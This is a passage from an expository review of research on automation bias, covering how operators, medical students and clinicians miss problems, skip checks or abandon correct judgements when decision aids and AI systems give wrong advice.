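Wrong support raised omission errors by 28.7 percentage points, to 77.8 percent, and commission errors by 56.9 points. Most of the 77.8 percent reflects the difficulty of the task, because students without an aid already missed almost half of the unsafe drugs. They rarely rejected a safe drug without an alert, so task difficulty explains much less of the commission errors.

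These rates also give a rough break-even point for this aid. If a missed unsafe drug and a rejected safe one count equally, correct support prevented about 0.43 errors per patient and wrong support added about 0.86. The benefit and harm would balance at a reliability of about 67 percent, where the support is wrong for one patient in three. This break-even point rests on the same assumptions as the one from the gauge experiment, so its closeness to the other estimates is probably partly luck.

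The experiment also found no sign that interruptions or complexity made the errors more common. In some cases, a dose calculation interrupted the student once. When the support was wrong, the interruption changed the omission rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The commission rate was 9.7 points lower with the interruption, which was within the range of chance. The more complex cases had 17 pieces of information and eight drugs to prescribe, compared with six pieces and three drugs in the simpler ones. Students with wrong support made slightly fewer errors in the complex cases, again within the range of chance.

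Neither result is good evidence that workload doesn't matter. Students without an aid missed 48.3 percent of the unsafe drugs in complex cases and 45.8 percent in simple ones, so the extra information hardly made the task harder. Interruptions happened only while a student was looking at drug information, and the analysis left out students who were never interrupted. This excluded those who never consulted the reference, and they may be the most likely to rely on the alerts. An interruption is also easier to cope with than a second task that needs continuous attention, especially when the half-finished order is still on the screen. Lyell and colleagues accept that more demanding competing tasks might have had a different effect.

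Automation bias can therefore occur when people have no other tasks, but some errors may occur only when they do. Parasuraman and colleagues measured how often people missed a moving pointer, which anyone looking at the gauge could see. People without other work had little reason not to look. The medical students had to compare each drug with a patient's history and perhaps consult a reference, which took effort even when they had nothing else to do.

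Lyell and Enrico Coiera suggested in a separate review that errors depend on how hard it is to verify the aid's output, and that competing tasks add to the difficulty. This could explain both results. An experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, which Lyell and colleagues describe, provides some support. People monitored gauges with marked danger zones better than plain numbers whose critical values they had to remember.

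An experiment with general practitioners fits this explanation less well, because harder cases reduced their unaided accuracy but did not increase commission errors. The explanation is plausible for omission errors, but it is less clear that difficulty makes people more likely to follow a wrong recommendation.

The dispute is partly about definitions. The flight simulations measured complacency by missed failures, whereas the prescribing study measured both missed problems and compliance with false alerts. A researcher can hold without contradiction that people neglect an easily visible gauge only when they are busy, and that they accept wrong advice even when they are not.

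In a more recent US Army study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 military aviators on a task battery derived from the one Parasuraman and colleagues had used. The aviators could hand any of four tasks over to automation that was 70 or 90 percent reliable, either on their own initiative or when the system prompted them. They were more likely to follow the prompts when they reported a higher workload. Greater use of the automation was associated with better scores, but not with a lower perceived workload.

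This fits the idea that busy people rely on automation more, but the prompts offered to take over a task and did not recommend a diagnosis. The aviators accepted help more often when they were busy, which may be sensible. Ranes and colleagues do not report how often they followed the automation when it was wrong, so the results do not show whether busy people also become worse at rejecting bad help.

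### Time pressure

People with less time to check an aid's advice might follow it more often. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) found in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* that people under time pressure did depend on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and reduced it when the aid was not. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, a follow-up to this line of work, people in the earlier studies who had enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Those in a hurry followed its advice and did at least as well as the aid alone.

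In later experiments by Rieger and Manzey (2020), reported in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, time pressure never improved overall performance. Participants screened X-ray images of luggage with a highly reliable aid, a less reliable aid or none, and had 4.5 seconds to inspect some images and 9 seconds for others. When the aid gave its advice before the inspection, time pressure made people do worse with or without an aid. When the advice came after the inspection, time pressure harmed only those without an aid. People working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

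Someone who sees the advice first may spend the few available seconds looking for confirmation, or may hardly look at all, while someone who inspects the image first has at least a rough judgement to compare with the advice. This is only a possible explanation, because the experiments measured only the results. If it is correct, the timing of an alert matters most when a decision is urgent. Letting operators inspect first is difficult at a console, because they often need the alert to know that there is anything to inspect.

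A later study, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support in a Visual Search Task* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022), used a simulated medical search task. Time pressure reduced people's performance only when they had no aid. However, people searched less when they had the aid, and the person and the aid together always did worse than the aid would have done alone. An aid can therefore keep time pressure from lowering average performance while people do less of the searching that would reveal the aid's mistakes.

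When the task is to judge the advice itself, time pressure does reduce accuracy. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024), participants accepted or rejected an aid's choice of uncrewed vehicle for a series of missions. With 12 seconds to decide instead of 25, they used the advice less accurately and detected fewer of the aid's errors. More information about the aid's reasoning improved accuracy overall but did not remove the effect of time pressure, probably because people also need time to read the explanation.

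There is much less evidence on aids that people believe to be AI. Swaroop and colleagues (2023) call it an open question how people respond to AI assistance under time pressure and which kinds of assistance work best. A 2026 experiment with pathologists varied time pressure and recorded whether they abandoned correct judgements.

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested 36 Belgian military cadets and officers in the role of drone operators. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without a recommendation from an AI system. The researchers report no effect of time pressure or AI advice on how often participants attacked, although they had expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI.

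The advice may still have influenced individual decisions, because recommendations to attack and to hold back could have changed them in opposite directions and left the overall attack rate the same. Salatino and colleagues do not report separate results for right and wrong recommendations, which are needed to count commission errors. Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had AI advice, with an average rating of 69 compared with 75 without it, on a scale from −100 to 100. Time pressure also lowered the ratings, from 73 to 71.

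## Why operators accept wrong advice: theories and experiments that record what they check

Suppose a decision aid reports a leak when the actual fault is a blocked filter, and the operator closes the isolating valve. The operator may not have looked at the level gauge, may have looked without taking in the reading, or may have seen that the level was steady and trusted the aid over the gauge. Each case is the same commission error, so researchers can't distinguish them by counting errors. To find out which is most common, they have to record what people check before they decide.

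### Proposed causes

The simplest explanation is that operators accept wrong advice to save effort. Comparing the level, pressure and flow takes longer than reading a diagnosis and usually leads to the same answer. Mosier and Skitka had this in mind when they described automation bias as using an aid as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut).

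People may also think the aid is more capable than they are. An operator who believes the software has learned from thousands of faults may defer to it as a junior engineer defers to a senior one, even after noticing a reading that doesn't fit its advice.

Or operators may share responsibility with the aid, much as people do with one another. Skitka cites research on social loafing, the tendency to try less hard in a group than alone. In one experiment, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

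Finally, operators may accept wrong advice because they are busy with other tasks. An operator who has a shift log to complete can rely on the aid to monitor the gauges without believing that it is more capable than they are or that it is responsible for the plant.

These explanations predict different behaviour. People who are saving effort or attending to other work should leave some readings unchecked, while people who defer to the aid's ability could read every gauge and still follow its advice. People who share responsibility could do either.

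A questionnaire after the gauge experiment gives some support to two of the explanations. Among the 39 aided students, those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. Those who believed that the aid made them more accurate also made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.59. But the students answered after the session, so some may have formed these views only to explain why they had followed the aid. The questions on effort asked how hard students had tried to improve their tracking and speed, so the answers are little evidence of whether students skipped checks to save work.

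In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined complacency and automation bias in a single model based on attention. In their model, a person's inclination to rely on an aid depends on features of the aid, such as its reliability, and characteristics of the person, such as their attitude to technology. When the person has other tasks to do, this inclination leads them to check less. If the aid is right, checking less does no harm, and they may check even less next time. Noticing a failure has the opposite effect. The same reduced attention produces an omission error when the aid fails to report a problem and a commission error when it gives wrong advice.

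Researchers can test the model's prediction that most people who follow wrong advice paid too little attention to the evidence against it, and that few weighed that evidence and rejected it.

### When it is reasonable not to check

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency. An operator with several things to watch cannot watch them all continuously, and the best strategy is to look least often at whatever is least likely to go wrong. Someone who follows this strategy perfectly will still miss some failures of a reliable aid. To call an operator complacent, a researcher must work out how often the operator should have looked and show that they looked less often. Moray and Inagaki called operators who check about as often as they should "eutactic", and pointed out that people can also check too much.

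The multitask experiment of Parasuraman and colleagues is open to this objection. People with a constant-reliability aid detected 33 percent of its failures, and they had ten seconds to respond to each one. Someone who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds and recognised every fault they saw would also catch about a third. Whether 30 seconds is too long depends on how much glancing more often would have worsened tracking and fuel management, the tasks the experimenters had asked participants to concentrate on.

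For a single piece of advice, we can write the condition for a worthwhile check as

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from following wrong advice and *c* the cost of the check. Suppose a wrongly closed valve costs three hours, a check of the gauges takes 30 seconds and always reveals an error, and time is the only cost. If the aid misdiagnoses one fault in 200, a check saves 54 seconds on average and is worth making. If it misdiagnoses one in 1,000, the average saving is about 11 seconds, and an operator with other work could reasonably skip the check. The value of checking also falls if the check is a poor one. With an aid that is wrong once in 200 times, a check that reveals only half of the errors saves just 27 seconds, less than it costs.

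The objection is sound, but some results are hard to defend as rational, however people weighed the effort of checking against the harm of a missed failure. In the same multitask experiment, the worse of the two constant aids failed seven times in every ten-minute block, while the varying aid failed 4.5 times on average and never more than seven. People with the worse constant aid therefore had at least as much reason to watch the gauges, but they missed most of its failures, while people with the varying aid noticed most of its failures. At least one group was probably not checking at the best rate.

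### A simulation that records each check

Manzey's group in Berlin used a simulation called AutoCAMS to compare what people checked with what they needed to check. It represents the life-support system of a space capsule, with subsystems for oxygen, nitrogen (which sets the cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. These normally run by themselves. Occasionally a part of the oxygen or nitrogen supply fails, for example a valve that leaks or sticks open or a sensor that gives false readings, and a red master alarm comes on.

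The operator has to identify the fault and choose the right repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which someone or something has to keep the affected subsystem stable. After a wrong choice, the alarm stays red and the problem continues. Meanwhile, the operator has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on a communication icon that appears about twice a minute.

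An aid can give a diagnosis with the alarm. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and history graphs, which are hidden until clicked. Each stays visible for ten seconds, and the computer logs every click.

The researchers worked out in advance which readings an operator would need to verify each diagnosis beyond doubt. Simple faults required two readings and harder ones three or four. For the most complex faults, the operator needed two readings and also had to intervene in the system twice and watch how it responded. The share of the required steps that an operator completed measures how thoroughly they verified the diagnosis.

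This supplies only part of the standard that Moray and Inagaki asked for, because it defines a complete check but does not determine whether one is worth the effort. The experimenters settled that question by telling participants that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The log is also easier to interpret than behaviour at a real console, where the gauges are always visible and an operator can check one at a glance.

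### The first wrong diagnosis

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) reported two experiments with this task in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. The degree of automation is how much of the work an aid does, from pointing out data to carrying out the action. The researchers expected people to check less and make more commission errors as the degree of automation increased.

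For the first experiment, they trained 56 engineering students for a day and assigned them at random to four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. The second had an aid that only diagnosed the fault, and the third had one that also listed the actions to take. In the fourth group, the aid carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed its diagnosis.

The students then worked through five 40-minute blocks, each with six faults. All groups diagnosed the faults by hand in the first and last blocks, and the aided groups had their aids in the middle three. The aids correctly diagnosed all 18 ordinary faults in those blocks but misdiagnosed an extra fault at the end of the fourth block.

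The aids were very helpful until then. In the first block, students identified between 81 and 87 percent of the faults correctly at the first attempt. Over the three blocks with an aid, aided students identified nearly all of them, while the unaided group identified 91 percent. Students whose aid carried out the repair accepted its diagnoses faster, after about 21 seconds instead of 28, although all three aided groups received the same diagnostic help.

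According to the log, aided students checked carefully, completing an average of 93.5 percent of the necessary steps. This share did not decline over the three blocks, but students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, so they seem to have learned to verify a diagnosis more efficiently. The share fell as faults became more complex, from 97.6 percent for the simplest to 91.1 percent for the most complex. For complex faults, most of the students whose aid carried out repairs opened the readings but tended to skip the interventions.

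Despite this, many students followed the wrong diagnosis:

| Group | Students who got the extra fault wrong |
|---|---|
| No aid | 1 of 14 |
| Aid gave a diagnosis | 6 of 14 |
| Aid also recommended actions | 7 of 14 |
| Aid also carried out the actions | 5 of 14 |

The unaided group's results show that the fault was not especially hard to identify, so the wrong advice probably caused most of the aided groups' errors. The experiment did not find the expected effect of the degree of automation, but with 14 students in each group, it could have missed even a substantial difference. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies by other researchers in which wrong advice did more harm when the aid supported more of the decision.

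Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it and 7 had not. Students who made the error had opened about as many of the necessary readings as those who avoided it.

The two groups spent the same time on each reading while the aid was right. When it was wrong, the students who detected the error slowed down, while those who missed it took as long as usual. The researchers concluded that many of the students who missed the error had kept clicking as trained but had stopped attending to the values, which they called "looking but not seeing". Timing alone cannot establish this, because a student who noticed the contradiction and immediately dismissed it would also have spent no extra time.

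### Three ways to make the same error

In the second experiment, the researchers asked participants what they had seen. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's earlier paper on the same experiment, *Misuse of automation*, reports that participants first had to pass a 45-minute test of managing faults by hand, so it is unlikely that many of them failed to understand the readings.

The 88 engineering students, in four groups of 22, all used the aid that carried out repairs. In every group, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. For two groups this was its first failure, after 5 correct diagnoses in one group and 20 in the other. The other two groups followed the same schedules but had also received a wrong diagnosis at the beginning. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the simulation stopped, and the student answered questions about which readings they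 had opened and how the critical values related to each other.

The researchers could distinguish three ways of making a commission error by comparing the answers with the log. A student might have left some necessary readings unopened, opened them all but been unable to report the contradiction, or reported the contradiction correctly and followed the aid anyway. Only the third is discounting, meaning that the student had the contrary evidence in mind but gave it too little weight.

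| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Aided students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 18 of 42 | 11 of 88 |
| Left necessary readings unopened | 7 | 6 |
| Opened all the necessary readings | 11 | 5 |
| of whom, could not report them correctly | not asked | 4 |
| of whom, reported the contradiction | not asked | 1 |

Only one of the 88 students followed the aid knowing that the readings contradicted it, and he could give no clear reason. This is the best direct evidence for the attentional model, and it counts against the idea that people often notice the conflict and defer to the machine's superior ability.

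The evidence for looking without seeing is weaker, because it rests on four people. Three of them said the nitrogen flow had been normal when it was much lower. They would have expected a normal flow if the aid's diagnosis had been right. They may not have registered the value when they opened it, or they may have read it and later remembered it as the diagnosis implied, like the airline pilots who recalled signs of fire that had not been present. Among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only 4 could not recall all the readings they had checked, so plain forgetting was rare. But the 77 students had found something odd in the readings, which would have made the readings easier to remember.

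Incomplete checks may not have caused every error they preceded. Manzey and colleagues reported that almost all the students who had never seen the aid fail skipped some of the checks, but only a minority of them followed the wrong diagnosis. Failing to open a reading is therefore a common lapse that usually does no harm.

Of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail, 2 followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 meeting their first failure. Among students who worked through all 20 correct diagnoses, those with an early failure opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings and the others opened 92.0 percent. Students rated their trust in the aid between blocks. These ratings dropped sharply after the early failure and slowly recovered, but the students' checking remained thorough. Trust ratings alone would not have shown this lasting effect.

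By contrast, a longer run of correct advice did not clearly increase the errors. Six of 22 students followed the first wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after 20. The model predicts an increase, and the numbers are too small to rule one out. Two hours with an aid also may not resemble the months or years over which an operator comes to depend on one.

Error rates varied considerably on essentially the same task. In the first experiment, 43 percent of aided students followed the first wrong diagnosis, and in the second, 20 percent did. In earlier AutoCAMS studies, some of which tested training, the figure ranged from 21 to 75 percent. The research is probably more useful for showing how operators come to make these errors than for any single rate.

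### Operators who have not slept

A further AutoCAMS experiment found that people checked more when they were tired, the opposite of what we would expect if people follow aids to save effort. It involved 32 engineering students, half with an aid that only diagnosed faults and half with one that also repaired them. Each student worked one session during the day and another between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students had the night session first.

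At night, students opened 97 percent of the readings they needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92 percent during the day, and spent about three seconds longer verifying it. The aid first failed at the end of the second session, which half the students completed during the day and half at night. Seven of the 16 students in the day group followed the wrong diagnosis, but only one of the 16 in the night group did.

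When the students took extra care at night, they rated their effort higher and responded more slowly to the communication icon. They seem to have known that they were likely to make mistakes and to have given the main task priority over the icon. People can evidently decide to put more effort into checking, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed tendency to do as little as possible. But students who stay up for one night, and know that researchers are interested in how they cope, may be more vigilant than operators in the third week of a night rota.

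Among the students in this experiment who met the failure by day, those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened 61.5 percent of the readings needed to check it, while those who rejected it had opened all of them. Those who followed it had also checked less during the preceding blocks. In the first of the 2012 experiments, incomplete checking had not clearly separated those who followed the wrong diagnosis from those who rejected it. Errors seem to arise both with and without incomplete checking, and which is more common may depend on who happens to be in a small sample.

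### Where people look

Eye movements provide a similar record for displays that are always visible. Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman studied air traffic controllers working with a conflict probe in a simulator. When the probe failed to announce a conflict, controllers were less likely to detect it than when they worked without the probe, and those who missed it had looked less at the radar display. These trained professionals looked less at the radar much as AutoCAMS participants left readings unopened.

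In 1997 Jacqueline Duley and colleagues superimposed the automated gauges on the tracking display, so that people could see both without looking away. If misses happened only because people were looking at something else, this should have prevented them, but people still monitored the automated gauges poorly. Manzey and colleagues cite the result as an early sign that people can look at information without taking it in. They also cite a later simulator study in which pilots looked at the indicator showing their flight computer's mode but still acted as if the computer were in a different mode.

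Eye tracking, like a log of mouse clicks, can prove that someone did not look at information, but it cannot prove that someone who looked took it in. Evidence that people looked without taking it in always depends on something else, such as what they report afterwards or how long they linger over an unexpected value.

### Looking up a drug

The prescribing experiment with 120 medical students also recorded verification by logging which entries each student opened in the on-screen drug reference and for how long. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, analysed these logs for the cases without interruptions.

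Students opened the reference entry for the unsafe drug in 47 percent of cases without alerts, but in only 15 percent when the system wrongly failed to flag that drug. The researchers varied the alerts within each student's set of cases, so the system almost certainly caused the drop.

Students who checked made fewer errors, but many still made them:

| | Opened the relevant entry | Did not open it |
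|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe drug, no alerts | 35% | 57% |
| Missed the unsafe drug, wrong alerts | 46% | 83% |
| Rejected the safe drug, wrong alerts | 46% | 83% |

The last two rows are the same by coincidence. Nearly half of the students who opened an entry that contradicted the false alert followed the alert anyway. Lyell and colleagues connect this with the looking-without-seeing effect, but the log is not enough to confirm the connection, because a drug entry is a page of text and the student has to find the relevant warning and apply it to the patient. Even without alerts, 35 percent of the students who opened the right entry missed the problem, so some failed to find or understand the warning.

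Among students who opened the reference, those who went on to obey a false alert had also spent less of their time on the case reading it, 24 percent compared with 30 percent for those who did not obey. The difference for missed drugs was smaller, at 25 and 28 percent.

Wrong alerts raised the share of unsafe drugs that students missed in these cases from 47 to 77 percent. By a rough estimate, fewer look-ups account for between 7 and 12 of those 30 percentage points. If students had opened the relevant entry as rarely as they did with wrong alerts, but otherwise performed as they did without alerts, they would have missed about 54 percent, 7 points more than without alerts. If they had opened it as often as they did without alerts, but otherwise performed as they did with wrong alerts, they would have missed about 65 percent, 12 points less than with wrong alerts.

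The rest must have another cause. When there were no alerts, students caught the unsafe drug 54 times without opening its entry, presumably because they already knew of the danger. When the alerts were wrong, they did so only 35 times, although far more of them left the entry unopened. The system's failure to flag the drug seems to have led some students to overlook problems they could have recognised from memory. If so, an aid can reduce thinking as well as checking, and a log of checks underestimates its influence.

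Another explanation is that a false alert accompanied each missed drug. A student who had dealt with the flagged drug might have felt that they had found the problem and stopped looking. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two kinds of error, because students could make both in the same case.

They also draw on a separate measurement of mental effort in the same students. Those who missed unsafe drugs had put less mental effort into the task than those who caught them, as the effort-saving explanation predicts. There was no such difference for commission errors. Obeying a false alert may therefore have a different cause from missing a problem that triggers no alert, at least when the person must decide whether to overrule an explicit warning.

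### Choosing when both readings are in view

Skitka's written scenarios removed the need to check. If people make commission errors because they discount the gauges, the students in the aircraft scenario described earlier should still have favoured the computer, but on average they did not.

The average could still hide opposite biases. Scores in the aircraft scenario peaked at −0.33 and +0.33, so many students did lean towards one source. But these peaks are what one would expect from sensible students with a harmless preference for one source when the two were equally reliable. In 12 of the 18 choices, one source was more reliable, and in half of those it was the computer. In the other 6, the two were equally reliable. A student who always followed the better source would score 6/18, or +0.33, by choosing the computer whenever the two were equal, and −0.33 by choosing the gauges. Of the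 personality measures, only closed-mindedness was related to the scores, with more closed-minded students leaning slightly more towards the computer.

Skitka also considered whether people prefer acting to doing nothing. In the gauge experiments, the aid's wrong instructions usually called for an action when the gauges implied that none was needed, so a preference for acting could have been mistaken for trust in automation. The aircraft scenario avoided this problem because both sources recommended shutting down an engine. In a second scenario, 69 other students imagined driving home late at night. For half of them, the car's computer warned of an overheating engine while the gauges appeared normal, and for the other half it was the reverse. The average score was −0.01, again almost exactly zero.

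These results agree with the AutoCAMS finding that few people knowingly override contrary readings. However, the distance to the nearest airport did not affect the students' choices, which may mean the danger did not feel real to them. A pilot with smoke in the cockpit might give an authoritative warning more weight than the students did.

### Whether "bias" is the right word

People usually call a judgement biased when it departs systematically from some standard, and critics of the term "automation bias" can point out that many studies of automation have no such standard. An operator who accepts a very reliable aid's advice without checking may be using their time well, even though this policy occasionally leads to an error. The term also suggests a prejudice in favour of machines, for which there is little evidence. Skitka's students followed whichever source was more reliable, and only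 one of the 11 students who made a commission error in the second AutoCAMS experiment had knowingly preferred the aid's diagnosis to the readings.

Defenders of the term can reasonably answer the second point that Mosier and Skitka's description covered how people seek information as well as how they weigh it. If an aid leads people to skip the evidence that would have contradicted it, their decisions will lean towards its advice even if they weigh everything they notice fairly. The prescribing log shows this happening, as students stopped looking up the drugs for which the system gave no alert.

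The objection about rational checking is harder to answer in general, because it depends on how much time and effort checking takes, which researchers seldom measure. It has less force in the AutoCAMS experiments. The students had clear instructions to verify every diagnosis, and most of those who followed the wrong one in the first experiment had already opened all the readings they needed, so they had made the effort to check and gained nothing from it. One could reply that opening a reading takes less effort than attending to it, so a student might sensibly open the readings to satisfy the experimenter while saving attention for other tasks. But that student would be following the instruction in form only, and an employer who relied on the log would wrongly believe that someone was verifying the aid.

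"Bias" fairly describes the direction in which an aid's errors pull people's decisions, but it is misleading as an explanation because it suggests that operators see the contrary evidence and give it too little weight. In the few experiments that can distinguish underweighting evidence from missing it, most operators had either not looked at the contrary evidence or not taken it in.

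## How often people abandon a correct judgement after wrong advice

In the AutoCAMS experiments, the aid gave its diagnosis together with the alarm, so the students had no chance to reach their own first. The results therefore show how often the students followed wrong advice, but not how often they abandoned a correct judgement. To measure that, researchers have to ask for a judgement before they show the advice. Most researchers who have done this studied doctors.

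This before-and-after design has four possible results:

| First judgement | Final judgement correct | Final judgement wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct answer kept | Reversal |
| Wrong | Correction | Error remains |

The aid's net effect on accuracy is the number of corrections minus the number of reversals. An aid that produces 50 corrections and 20 reversals raises accuracy by as much as one that produces 30 corrections and no reversals, but it causes 20 errors that people would not have made alone. Counting only reversals is just as incomplete, because it can make a useful aid look harmful.

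The table does not show whether the advice was right. A reversal in the strict sense requires wrong advice, but people can also drop a correct answer because they misread good advice or have second thoughts. Several of the clinical studies do not report how often the system was wrong, so their "negative consultations" include every change from a right answer to a wrong one.

### Three rates from the same data

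Suppose operators of a cooling circuit diagnose 200 faults and get 140 right from the gauges alone. The aid then gives a wrong diagnosis on 28 of those 140 faults, and the operators switch to it 14 times. The 14 reversals are 7 percent of all judgements, 10 percent of the judgements that were correct at first, and 50 percent of the correct judgements that were followed by wrong advice.

A plant manager can use the 7 percent figure to estimate how much harm to expect from this aid with these operators. The 50 percent figure measures how often the operators gave way when they were right and the aid was wrong. If a new version of the aid made half as many errors and the operators behaved as before, the 7 percent would fall to 3.5 percent and the 50 percent would stay the same.

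A low rate among all judgements can therefore mean that people resist wrong advice, that they seldom receive any, or that their first judgements are so often wrong that they have few correct ones to abandon. Clinical researchers have mostly reported this rate, which is the least informative of the three rates about automation bias.

### Reversals among doctors and nurses

In *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) tested two diagnostic programs, Iliad and Quick Medical Reference, at three American medical centres. The 216 participants were senior physicians, residents and final-year medical students. Each listed possible diagnoses for nine difficult cases, first alone and then with one of the programs. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere on the list, so a reversal meant only dropping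 the right diagnosis from the list, a milder error than acting on a wrong one.

In two other frequently cited studies, participants searched for information themselves instead of using an aid that recommends an answer. Westbrook, Coiera and Gosling (2005), in *Do Online Information Retrieval Systems Help Experienced Clinicians Answer Clinical Questions?*, had 75 doctors and nurses answer questions about eight clinical scenarios before and after searching an online library. In a 2006 study by McKibbon and Fridsma, 23 primary care physicians each looked up two questions in electronic sources of their choice, including Google. Preddie (2008), in *Clinician-selected Electronic Information Resources do not Guarantee Accuracy in Answering Primary Care*, reviews that study and gives the counts. People who change a correct answer after a search may have searched badly or misunderstood what they read,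 so these results are only loosely related to automation bias.

The fourth set of results comes from Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), which also contains the data behind the review Goddard published with Roudsari and Wyatt. In the thesis experiment, a version of which appeared in a journal in 2014, 26 general practitioners each prescribed for 20 fictional patients before and after seeing a recommendation.

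| Study | Judgements | Correct at first | Corrections | Reversals | Reversals as a share of all judgements | Reversals as a share of correct first judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | 1,935 | 764 | 232 | 117 | 6% | 15% |
| Westbrook and colleagues | 600 | 29% | 33% | 7% | 7% | about 25% |
| McKibbon and Fridsma | 46 | 18 | 6 | 5 | 11% | 28% |
| Goddard | 520 | 262 | 68 | 27 | 5% | 10% |

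The last column is calculated from the others. The percentages from Westbrook's team are slightly inconsistent. If 29 percent of answers were correct at first, 33 percent changed from wrong to right and 7 percent changed from right to wrong, 55 percent should be correct at the end, but the team reports 50 percent. The shares of changed answers may come from a slightly smaller set of answers than the totals.

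Goddard's thesis adds an experiment by Berner and colleagues, with 21 reversals in 272 cases, or 8 percent. Summaries of the older research usually give a reversal rate of 6 to 11 percent. The 11 percent figure comes from a study with 5 reversals in 46 answers, so the true rate in that study could easily be from about 4 to 24 percent.

Corrections outnumbered reversals in all four studies in the table, though by only one answer in McKibbon and Fridsma's. The reversal rates differ more when they are calculated as a share of correct first judgements. Clinicians in Westbrook's and Friedman's studies reversed similar shares of all their answers, but Westbrook's started with far fewer correct answers and abandoned about a quarter of them.

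### Advice that was wrong 30 percent of the time

Goddard's experiment is the most useful of the four because Goddard set the reliability of the simulated system, which gave correct advice in 364 of the 520 cases and wrong advice in the other 156. The doctors' accuracy rose from 50 to 58 percent, and 15 of the 26 doctors made at least one reversal.

Goddard divides the 27 reversals by the 156 cases with wrong advice, which gives 17 percent. But in many of those cases the doctor's first answer was wrong, so there was no correct judgement to abandon. The thesis does not report how many of the 156 followed a correct first answer. If about half did, as in the experiment as a whole, the doctors gave up a correct answer on 27 of about 79 occasions, or 34 percent. By the same reasoning, they replaced a wrong answer with the correct one on 68 of about 181 occasions when the advice was right, or 38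 percent.

On this estimate, the doctors were almost as ready to accept bad advice as good. Goddard reached a similar conclusion by looking at the 95 switches between right and wrong answers. Of these, 28 percent went from right to wrong, close to the share expected if the doctors could not tell which 30 percent of the advice was bad.

The doctors could not reread the case once the advice appeared. Goddard wanted to keep them from improving simply by taking a second look, but the restriction also kept them from checking the advice against the patient's details, which made wrong advice hard to recognize. Console operators can usually go back to the gauges, and those who do have a better chance of spotting bad advice.

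Some of the abandoned answers were probably close to guesses. On a six-point scale, the doctors' average confidence in their first answers was 3.8 when they later switched and 4.5 when they did not. The experiment counts lucky guesses as correct judgements along with well-founded diagnoses, although abandoning a guess is far less worrying. General distrust of the system did not always prevent reversals. Of the four doctors who said afterwards that they had found it unreliable, two had still made one or two reversals.

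### Changes of mind without any advice

McKibbon, Lokker and colleagues (2013), in *Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches*, recorded how often people change their answers on a second attempt without help. They asked 110 primary care physicians 14 yes-or-no questions about treatments. Each physician then answered all 14 again, four after searching PubMed, a database of medical research, for evidence and the other ten without help. The researchers picked the four at random, usually two that the physician had answered correctly and two wrongly.

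Physicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 9 percent of the questions where they had searched for information and 4 percent of those where they had not. Among answers that were correct at first, the figures were about 18 and 6 percent. Roughly a third of the apparent reversals after a search would therefore have happened without one, even though most participants finished the task in under half an hour.

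The effect is large enough to change how the other results should be interpreted. McKibbon and colleagues cite two earlier studies of Medline searches in which participants changed 4.5 and 10.5 percent of answers from correct to wrong. If those participants changed their answers as readily as the physicians here, searching did almost no harm in the first study and considerable harm in the second.

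The experiments by Friedman, Westbrook and Goddard had no condition in which people answered twice without help, so their reversal rates include an unknown number of ordinary changes of mind. The problem is probably worst for difficult questions with few possible answers, because people guessing between two options will often choose the other one the second time.

### Pathologists and a real AI system

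The most detailed recent study of reversals is *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). Its 28 participants were nearly all pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. They estimated from tissue images what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Laboratories use this estimate to decide whether a sample is suitable for genetic testing, because a test can miss a mutation if too few cells come from the tumour. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25 percent tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true value.

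The experts first judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI system that displayed its own estimate, the cells it had detected and some examples to explain its reasoning. In both rounds, they had ten seconds each for half of the images and as long as they liked for the rest. The researchers used a working system and did not plant any errors. The system was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial mistakes on the others.

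Of the 560 judgements with AI, 38 (just under 7 percent) were reversals, in which a correct first estimate became wrong after a wrong AI estimate. Only 29 were corrections, so when experts abandoned their first answer for the AI's, they made a mistake more often than they fixed one.

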